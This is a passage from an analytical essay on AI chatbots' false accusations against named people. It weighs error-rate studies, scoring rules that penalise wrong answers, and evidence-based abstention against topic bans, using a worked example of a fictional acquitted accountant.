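The chatbots also corrected more of the claims in 2025 than in 2024, 65% compared with 51%, although NewsGuard emphasises the rise in falsehoods. If the mix of answers stayed the same for questions the chatbots already answered in 2024, then of every 31 questions they stopped declining, 17 got a false answer and 14 got a correct one.

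By the earlier test, in which a block is worthwhile if $f \cdot H > t \cdot L$, declining those 31 questions was better if

$$17H > 14L, \quad \text{or} \quad H > 0.82\,L$$

So if a false answer does at least as much harm as going without a true one, the chatbots should have kept declining, even if nobody they turned away would have found the truth elsewhere. An invented accusation usually does much more harm than a missing answer, so these figures seem to support Palacios-González.

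This calculation is unreliable for several reasons. Each audit uses a different set of only ten claims, so one widely believed story can change the result considerably. The rate of repeated falsehoods rose from 20% to 35% between July and August 2025, and the chatbots can't have become that much worse in a month. A third of the prompts also come from an imagined propagandist rather than someone who wants to know the truth.

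In 2024, many of the chatbots declined to answer because the event was more recent than their training data, not because of its topic. By 2025, they could search the web and were more willing to answer, but NewsGuard found that they treated propaganda sites as credible. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that both changes made the chatbots more accurate for some prompts but also led them to spread more misinformation.

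Individual products also differ widely from the average. The Decoder reports that in August 2025, Claude repeated 10% of the false claims and Gemini about 17%. Perplexity, an AI search tool, repeated almost half, though it had corrected every claim a year earlier. A rule that made all of these tools decline to answer would have prevented far more errors in Perplexity than in Claude.

More recent results are somewhat better than those of August 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated falsehoods just over 28% of the time. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They asked about each story once neutrally and once as if it were true, and left out the malicious prompts. The chatbots corrected the story about three-quarters of the time.

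NPR also compared AI answers with ordinary search results, which bears on Palacios-González's claim that people "can just search". NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood. Chatbots still failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often, and Bing's did worst. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers contained useful context.

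So for some questions, sending a user from a chatbot to a search engine makes them less likely to learn the truth. However, the chatbots could find fact-checks of these stories that NewsGuard had already published, and nobody publishes fact-checks about an ordinary bookkeeper. Morgan Wack, a researcher interviewed by NPR, has found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, which is often the case when a private person is the subject of an angry blog post.

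Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it published corrections.

A few of these tests involved accusations against named people. In 2025 NewsGuard asked chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep", a claim from a Russian influence operation. TechBriefly (2025) reports that the French chatbot Le Chat repeated false claims involving President Macron and his wife in 58% of its English answers and 31% of its French ones. These rates are alarming, but they concern famous people who were the targets of deliberate lies.

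### Do the sources support the answers?

The most widely quoted error rate for AI search comes from Webb (2026), *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, carried out the study at the request of the New York Times. It ran factual questions from the SimpleQA set through Google and compared the AI overviews with the known answers. It then used another AI model to check every claim in each overview against the cited sources.

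Oumi could assess 1,609 answers from the newer version of the overviews, which uses Gemini 3. About 91% answered the question correctly, but 842 of the 1,472 correct answers (57%) also contained at least one claim that the sources didn't support.

The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers that users couldn't verify rose from 37% to 56% between Gemini 2 and Gemini 3. Webb's figures show that these are shares of all overviews, correct or not, on only 158 questions that appeared in both rounds. The problem probably got worse, but the evidence for the increase is much weaker than the evidence for the current level.

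The 91% figure measures only whether overviews got the requested fact right. An overview that correctly gave a man's birthplace when asked, but falsely added that he had a criminal conviction, would count as correct. The check against sources should catch the false conviction, but would count it the same as a trivial unsupported claim. A claim marked unsupported may still be true and appear on a page that the overview didn't cite.

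Xu and colleagues split overviews into 98,020 claims and judged 11% to be unsupported, compared with about a third in Oumi's analysis. One likely reason is that Oumi checked each claim only against the passages that Google's links highlighted, while Xu and colleagues used the text of the whole page. Oumi also used questions from SimpleQA, which are deliberately difficult, whereas Xu and colleagues used popular searches.

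The automatic checkers make mistakes too. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical overviews, used an earlier, public version of Oumi's checker. Human reviewers disagreed with the checker 19 times, and in 16 of those they thought the source did support the claim. Oumi checked 25 accurate overviews by hand and found that the newer version of its checker had made few errors, but that is a small sample.

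Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, while another 7% didn't appear in the text that the researchers could retrieve. The 4.1% figure may be the most useful for questions about wrongdoing. A contradicted claim is more serious because the overview has misreported a page it used, as it would by turning an acquittal into a conviction.

Xu and colleagues also found that the quality of the sources had little to do with whether the overview reported them accurately. The sites that overviews cited were on average more credible than the other results on the first page. So even when an overview cites a respected newspaper that readers have good reason to trust, the newspaper may not have made the accusation attributed to it.

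In the medical study, only about half of the 24,060 statements came with a source that the researchers could use to score them, so a reader often had nothing to check. One overview included advice to keep a child awake, which was not in any of the pages it cited.

### What a direct test would have to measure

The developers of Apertus, an open language model, ran the closest thing to a direct test of misconduct questions. In *Apertus* (2025), they worry that a user will ask about a private person, get a false answer, assume that the model knows something undisclosed, and act on it. Palacios-González called very similar reasoning "The-AI-Knows-Something Fallacy". The model consistently refused to give information about private individuals, though it did less well when a name resembled a public figure's.

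A year later, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) tested whether new versions of the model would correct a false accusation by asking them about nonexistent lawsuits against private people. They rejected the false assumption almost every time, except in a language with little training text, and did better than other commonly used open models. This is encouraging because many of the prompts that produced false accusations, including Volokh's question about law schools, also assumed that there was something to find.

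But a model that denied every lawsuit would pass this test with a perfect score, and it would be useless to someone whose landlord really has been sued. NewsGuard's audits have the same gap, since all of their claims are false. A full test would also need people with a real, published record:

| What the tool does | Person with a published record | Person without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the wrongdoing | Accurate warning | False accusation |
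| Reports finding nothing | Missed warning | Accurate answer |
| Refuses | Missed warning, unless the user finds it elsewhere | No accusation, but no help in clearing the person |

The Apertus test and NewsGuard's audits cover parts of the right-hand column, and Noels and colleagues' work on politicians' omitted crimes covers part of the left-hand column. No published test seems to measure the whole table for the same tool. Without one, nobody can put current values on $f$ and $t$, the shares of misconduct questions that would get a false accusation and a true and useful answer, respectively. Oumi's study does not establish that 9% of answers about people's records are false, nor does the Apertus test establish that almost none are.

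Such a test would have to be large. In the example of the selector with 200 applicants, a tool that wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent people was far better than one that flagged 2%. To be 95% confident that a tool's rate is below 0.1%, a tester who finds no false accusations at all needs a sample of $n$ innocent people such that

$$(1 - 0.001)^n \leq 0.05$$

This requires testing the tool on about 3,000 people, and more if it accuses even one of them. Many should be people who seldom appear in the news, because models probably make the most errors about such people. The tester would also need to word the question in several ways, since "Who is she?" and "What was she accused of?" can produce different mistakes.

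Testing with made-up names would take less work and would avoid spreading accusations against real people. But it can't measure how often a tool confuses one real person with another, as Bing did with Jeffery Battle, or blames a reporter like Martin Bernklau for the crimes he wrote about.

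## Deciding by evidence instead of topic

A topic-based restriction depends only on what a question is about. Under evidence-based abstention, a tool declines to answer any question for which its evidence is too weak. A company that builds such a tool must decide how strong the evidence has to be before the tool links a named person to wrongdoing.

### How sure the tool should be

Suppose a tool has drafted an answer that contains one damaging claim about a person, and $p$ is the probability that the claim is true. Let $B$ be the value of giving a true warning and $C$ the cost of making a false accusation, both measured against refusing. Refusing then scores zero, and the tool should answer when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

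$$pB > (1-p)\,C$$

Adding $pC$ to both sides gives $p(B+C) > C$, so the tool should answer when

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

The threshold is 0.9 if a false accusation is nine times as bad as a true warning is good, and 0.99 if it is 99 times as bad. The jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer would imply a threshold of about 0.91, though he was writing about criminal punishment.

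$B$ depends on what users can do after a refusal. If the tool shows links when it declines, and half the users find the truth through them, answering adds only half as much. That would raise the threshold in the first example from 0.9 to about 0.95.

If a true warning has any value, the threshold is below 1, so good enough evidence can reach it. A topic-based restriction in effect sets the threshold at 1 or higher for every question in the class. No probability exceeds 1, so the tool declines even when a court's own website records the conviction. Refusing every such question would be right if true warnings had no value, or if a false accusation were infinitely bad. Palacios-González argued only that people could find the true answers elsewhere, which makes $B$ small but not zero.

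The earlier test for blocking a class of questions, $f \cdot H > t \cdot L$, is the same rule applied to the whole class at once. Suppose people ask a tool 1,000 questions about wrongdoing, and it drafts an accusation in reply to each. For 600 of them it has good evidence, and 98% of those drafts are true. For the other 400 it has little to go on, and only half are true. If $C$ is nine times $B$, three policies give these results:

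| Policy | True warnings | False accusations | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer everything | 788 | 212 | $-1{,}120B$ |
| Answer only above the threshold | 588 | 12 | $+480B$ |

A company that can only refuse everything or answer everything should refuse. OpenAI was roughly in that situation in early 2023, when ChatGPT described real and invented cases in the same confident style. Answering selectively is better, but only if the tool can identify which 600 drafts have good evidence.

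### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose a way of scoring language models that amounts to the same rule. Each test question would come with a confidence threshold, $T$. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake loses $T/(1-T)$ points. With a threshold of 0.5, a mistake costs one point, and with a threshold of 0.9 it costs nine. A model that has probability $p$ of being right can expect to score

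$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{T}{1-T}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $T$. If a company sets $T$ at $C/(B+C)$, the penalty works out as $C/B$. Taking nine points off for each false accusation therefore rewards a model for accusing people only when it is more than 90% sure.

Some Indian entrance exams deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and candidates are told this in advance. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for AI tests to state the penalty too, because it determines when a guess is worthwhile. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but possibly less than for a fair answer that included a hallucination.

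Their scheme penalizes all mistakes equally, as they acknowledge, so an invented conviction counts no more than a wrong birthday. They consider it impractical to match penalties to real harm, which varies with the problem, the application and the users. For a general exam they are probably right. But a company can see that some errors are much worse than others without measuring the harm of each one, and it could set a much higher threshold for damaging claims about people than for ordinary facts. The subject would then affect how much evidence the tool needs, but the tool could still answer when it had enough.

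The rule also works for questions that name nobody, such as the one Palacios-González asked about philosophers. The tool has to apply it to each name separately, and even then errors accumulate. In a list of ten people, each with a 90% chance of belonging there, on average one entry will be wrong, and the chance that the whole list is right is only 35%. If a user asks for five examples and the tool has good evidence for only two, it should give only those two.

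### Problems with the rule

The calculation is reliable only if $p$ is well calibrated, meaning that claims the tool rates as 95% likely turn out to be true 95% of the time. If only 70% of those claims are true and $C$ is nine times $B$, the average answer is worth $0.7B - 2.7B = -2B$. An overconfident tool that follows the rule can therefore do more harm than one that refuses everything.

Good calibration on average isn't enough either, because it can hide frequent errors about little-known people. Imagine that a tool rates 1,000 claims as 95% likely to be true, 900 about famous people and 100 about little-known people. If 891 of the first group and 59 of the second are true, the total is 950, exactly as predicted. But 41 of the 100 claims about little-known people are false accusations. Henderson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT could accurately report what Richard Nixon was accused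 of, but might fall back on a "best guess" for people who seldom appeared in its training text. A company should therefore measure calibration separately for little-known people, who are also the least likely to complain.

There are some ways to estimate $p$. Kalai and colleagues cite research that found that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is correct, and that inconsistent answers to related questions can expose a hallucination. Many of the fabrications from 2023 might have failed a consistency check, including R.R.'s supposed guilty plea and the lists of philosophers, which changed from one answer to the next. But if a model has learned to associate a court reporter like Martin Bernklau with the crimes in his articles, it may produce the same false story every time and pass the check.

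A second objection is that $B$ and $C$ fall on different people. In the example with 1,000 questions, answering selectively helps 588 users and harms 12 people who never agreed to the risk. Adding the two together treats the harm to those 12 as acceptable if users benefit enough, and someone who thinks people have a right not to be falsely accused may reject the whole calculation.

I think this objection is a reason to set $C$ very high rather than to refuse everything, because refusals also harm people who had no say, as the case of Randi W. shows. A user can catch an error by checking the source, but the accused person usually doesn't know the answer exists. Companies suffer little from either wrong answers or refusals, so we can't rely on them to choose a fair threshold unless outsiders can see it and test whether the tool follows it.

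The rule also has to cover reassuring answers, because "I found no accusations" can be wrong too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a builder has a published record of fraud, and the tool finds 80% of such records. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8%. If the tool finds only half of such records, the chance after an empty search is still about 18%. A reassuring answer should therefore name the sources the tool searched, and it needs its own threshold.

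### One question about an accountant

Suppose a café owner asks whether Nora Quill, a fictional accountant in Leeds, has ever stolen from a client. In 2016 a client accused her of taking £8,000 and prosecutors charged her, but a jury acquitted her in 2018. In 2021 an unrelated bookkeeper in Bristol, also called Nora Quill, admitted stealing from a client.

The tool must first work out which Nora Quill the café owner means. If it finds the Bristol conviction and judges that there is an 80% chance the convicted woman is the right Nora Quill, $p$ can't be higher than 0.8, however reliable the court record is. The tool could compare towns, ages and employers, or ask the café owner for another detail.

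Noels and colleagues' test on politicians showed that mistaken identity is common enough to matter, and the Munich case suggests that retrieval doesn't prevent it. Better scoring might not solve this. Kalai and colleagues exclude ambiguities that only outside context can settle, so a model could do well on their tests and still be very confident about the wrong person named Quill.

Next, the tool searches court records, decisions by professional regulators and news reports. It may miss the one page that matters, or count the same story several times. Suppose 1% of accountants have stolen from a client, and a certain kind of news report is 50 times as likely to appear about a thief as about an honest accountant. One such report raises the probability of theft from 1% to about 34%. A second, independent report raises it to about 96%, which is above a threshold of 90%. If the second newspaper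 merely copied the first, the probability stays at 34%. A tool that counts links without checking where each story came from will greatly overestimate the probability of theft.

Kalai and colleagues note that several studies have found fewer hallucinations when models can search. But the usual scoring still rewards guessing when a search doesn't produce a confident answer, so search alone doesn't teach a model to abstain. The chatbots that NPR and NewsGuard tested in 2026 failed to correct some false stories even with web access. The Apertus test is more encouraging because it suggests that a model can learn to resist a false assumption about a lawsuit.

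After drafting an answer, the tool should split it into separate claims and check each one against the retrieved text, because the chance of an error grows with each added claim. Xu and colleagues found that 11% of claims in AI Overviews were unsupported. If each claim in a five-claim answer independently carried that risk, only about 56% of such answers would have no unsupported claims.

Quotations are the easiest claims to check, since a program can search for the exact words. Volokh has suggested that a company might be negligent if it doesn't check that quotations exist in the training data. *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, his post on The Volokh Conspiracy, adds that if such checks prove infeasible, the program could stop using quotation marks except in fiction and hypotheticals, because readers take the marks to mean that the words are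 real. In many of his own tests, most of the quotations were wrong. For a tool that retrieves documents, removing the marks would be a poor substitute for checking, because the accusation would remain and readers would lose the exact wording when it was genuine.

Volokh also proposes that the program automatically recheck any draft that seems to allege misconduct before showing it to the user. He had asked GPT-4 for ten real examples of American law professors convicted of crimes. It gave two, and the first was a real professor who had supposedly faced plagiarism allegations in 2004 but had not been convicted. When Volokh asked for more about the allegations, GPT-4 withdrew them. Most users would never ask that second question, so he suggests making the check automatic.

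The check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the draft. Suppose 80% of the drafted accusations are true, and the check wrongly rejects 10% of those. If it catches 90% of the false accusations, about 97% of the remaining accusations are true. If it catches only 30% because it repeats the model's mistakes, about 84% are true, which is still below a 90% threshold.

Checking against documents should therefore work better than asking the same model again. When Volokh asked for a source on R.R.'s guilty plea, ChatGPT produced more made-up evidence. Automatic checks against sources can be too strict, as human reviewers found with Oumi's checker in the medical study. For accusations, too strict is better than too lenient if $C$ is much larger than $B$, but rejecting a true claim may still mean that someone misses a warning.

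The answer must also state who accused Quill and how the case ended. A tool that finds only the 2016 report could write that prosecutors charged her with theft, which is true but badly misleading because she was acquitted. When a tool finds a charge without a verdict, it should search again for the outcome and tell the user if it doesn't find one. A tool that finds the acquittal may still misreport it, since AI Overviews sometimes contradict the pages they cite.

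A tool could also meet any threshold by adding "according to", because "According to a newspaper, a client accused her of theft" is almost certainly true whether or not she stole anything. It should therefore check both that the accusation was really made and that the conclusion a reader will probably draw from it is likely to be true. For Quill, the acquittal has to appear in the same sentence as the charge or an adjacent one.

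Even then, Quill may lose a client who had never heard about the case until they read the answer. But if the café owner has already heard a rumour, learning about the acquittal could help her. A reasonable compromise is for the tool to mention the case when somebody asks about theft and leave it out of a general profile.

Dates cause similar trouble. A 2017 article that describes Quill as awaiting trial will still be online in 2026, and a model may repeat its present tense. The tool should give the dates of the alleged theft, the charge and the verdict instead of relying on the date the website last updated the page. It can then weigh the age of the information along with the other criteria European regulators use for delisting. Tools may still miss later developments, as Full Fact found with its own corrections.

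If a claim fails at any stage, the tool can omit it and answer the rest. If too little remains, it can show links to the court and the regulator, or explain that it couldn't confirm which Quill the records concern. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, omitting details and asking questions as alternatives to a plain "I don't know". But a refusal that appears only when the tool has found something bad can suggest that Quill is guilty. Offering the same links for everyone, whatever the search found, would reduce that risk.

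A good answer about Quill would be about three sentences long. It would say that a client accused the Leeds accountant in 2016 and that a jury acquitted her in 2018, with a link to each source, and that the tool found no other reports in the records it searched. If the café owner might come across the Bristol conviction, the answer could add that the person convicted was someone else, as Microsoft's special answer did for Bernklau.

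An answer is reliable only if every stage works very well. If identifying the person, finding the records, checking the claims, reporting the outcome and dating it each succeed 98% of the time, and their failures are independent, the complete answer is right only about 90% of the time. At 99% each, it is right about 95% of the time. Some failures only leave out a detail and don't produce a false accusation. But a company can't reach a threshold of 0.99 for serious claims by improving just one stage.

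### What developers have published

In 2023 Volokh found no reference to libel, defamation or reputation in OpenAI's 100-page technical report on GPT-4, although the report listed harms such as advice on self-harm, hateful content and help with planning attacks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 version of its public rules for how its models should behave, does list sharing "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of an error. The suggested remedies include avoiding factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. These remedies fit evidence-based abstention better than a ban.

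By contrast, the same document's privacy rule requires the model to refuse requests for a person's private or sensitive details, even if they are already on the web. Whether a detail is private or sensitive depends partly on context. For public figures, the model should be able to give generally public information that is unlikely to cause harm if disclosed, and it should cite sources for personal data when possible. The rule is root-level, so neither users nor developers who build on OpenAI's models can override it.

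The rule's examples mostly concern contact details. A model should give the office telephone number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal one, and list estate agents in a Texas town. If someone asks for the home addresses and credit card details of a company's employees, it should decline and suggest a proper way to approach the company. OpenAI favours partial answers over bare refusals, and marks a flat "Sorry, I can't help with that" as a violation even in this last case.

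The privacy rule is harder to apply to Nora Quill. The inclusion of estate agents suggests that people who offer services to the public can expect some questions about their work. But a theft charge is clearly sensitive, and disclosing it would harm her even if the answer were accurate. Read strictly, the phrase "unlikely to cause harm through disclosure" would even rule out answers about a politician's corruption, which OpenAI presumably doesn't intend. A cautious model following this rule could refuse nearly all questions about wrongdoing.

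Someone who already has the documents can get around this. The October 2025 version allows the model to summarise or translate text that the user supplies, even if it contains sensitive information, because the user can already read it. In one example, the model extracts names and telephone numbers from an alumni directory. A café owner who opened a link to a report about Quill could paste in the text and ask what happened. This makes links a more useful fallback, but only for people who think of pasting in the text.

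OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty now includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Another of the five values is strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Together, these values support giving a careful answer to a question about an accountant's record.

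Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, but he notes that the description of what root-level rules are for now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. That could make models more reluctant to answer questions about people like Quill. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A worked example about a difficult case, such as an acquitted accountant, would probably help more than another about telephone numbers.

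Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. The constitution, published in January 2026, mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. A model given the reasons why false accusations are harmful might handle unusual cases better than one given only a list of rules. But outsiders will find it harder to predict whether the model will answer a particular question, or to show that it handled one wrongly.

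Google gives even less to go on, since it doesn't publish its criteria for withholding AI Overviews.

Published rules describe what a company intends, but its products may not follow them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) presents tests that measure how closely models follow the spec. These tests would be more useful with paired questions about people with and without a published record of wrongdoing, and with scoring that penalizes false accusations more heavily than missed warnings.

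### When a topic limit still makes sense

So far, $B$ has included only the benefits of a true warning. But a true answer can also do undeserved harm to the person it describes. If $V$ is its value to the asker and to anyone who depends on them, and $h$ is that harm, then

$$B = V - h$$

When $h$ is at least as large as $V$, $B$ is zero or negative, and no amount of evidence can justify answering. A fixed limit is then the right policy, because checking whether the claim is true would be wasted effort.

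The case for a limit is clearest for questions about children. Hardly anybody needs a search tool to tell them that a 13-year-old stole from a shop, and an answer could follow the child for decades. A limit on naming minors as wrongdoers would therefore withhold little that people need. It needs some exceptions, such as historical cases and people whose serious crimes the courts have allowed the press to report. It also shouldn't stop a tool from answering questions about adults who harm children, as a filter for words about child abuse easily could.

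The case for a limit is weaker for private adults, because people who are private in most respects may still hold positions of trust. Quill isn't a public figure, but her clients give her access to their money. A limit based on her lack of fame would hide what they need to know. A better limit would cover matters unrelated to any role the person holds, such as an old drink-driving conviction when somebody asks about a retired neighbour. The user's reason for asking is often unclear, so the company has to judge whether answers about such matters do more good than harm on average.

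Limits on weak sources are easier to defend. An anonymous post or a single angry blog will rarely bring $p$ near 0.9, so a tool could refuse to base any accusation on such material without examining each post. This limit depends on evidence and applies to every subject. It would exclude some true warnings about harassment that appear first in anonymous posts and never reach a court or a newspaper. But the posts would remain available through ordinary search, where readers can see that they are anonymous.

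The ban that Palacios-González wanted fits best when a model can't retrieve anything. Such a model can't show a source or check for an acquittal, and users can't tell what it knows from what it is guessing. For little-known people, nearly all of its accusations may fall below the threshold, so it should decline all such questions and direct users to a search. It could still answer questions about Nixon or Dr Crippen, whose misconduct is described in many texts.

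A temporary block on the whole topic also makes sense when a company discovers that its search tool has started to invent accusations. The company can switch off written answers about wrongdoing within hours, while The Volokh Conspiracy's notice-and-blocking would stop only the accusations that somebody had already reported. But emergency blocks tend to stay, as OpenAI's name filter did, so this one should have an end date, and the tool should keep showing links in the meantime.
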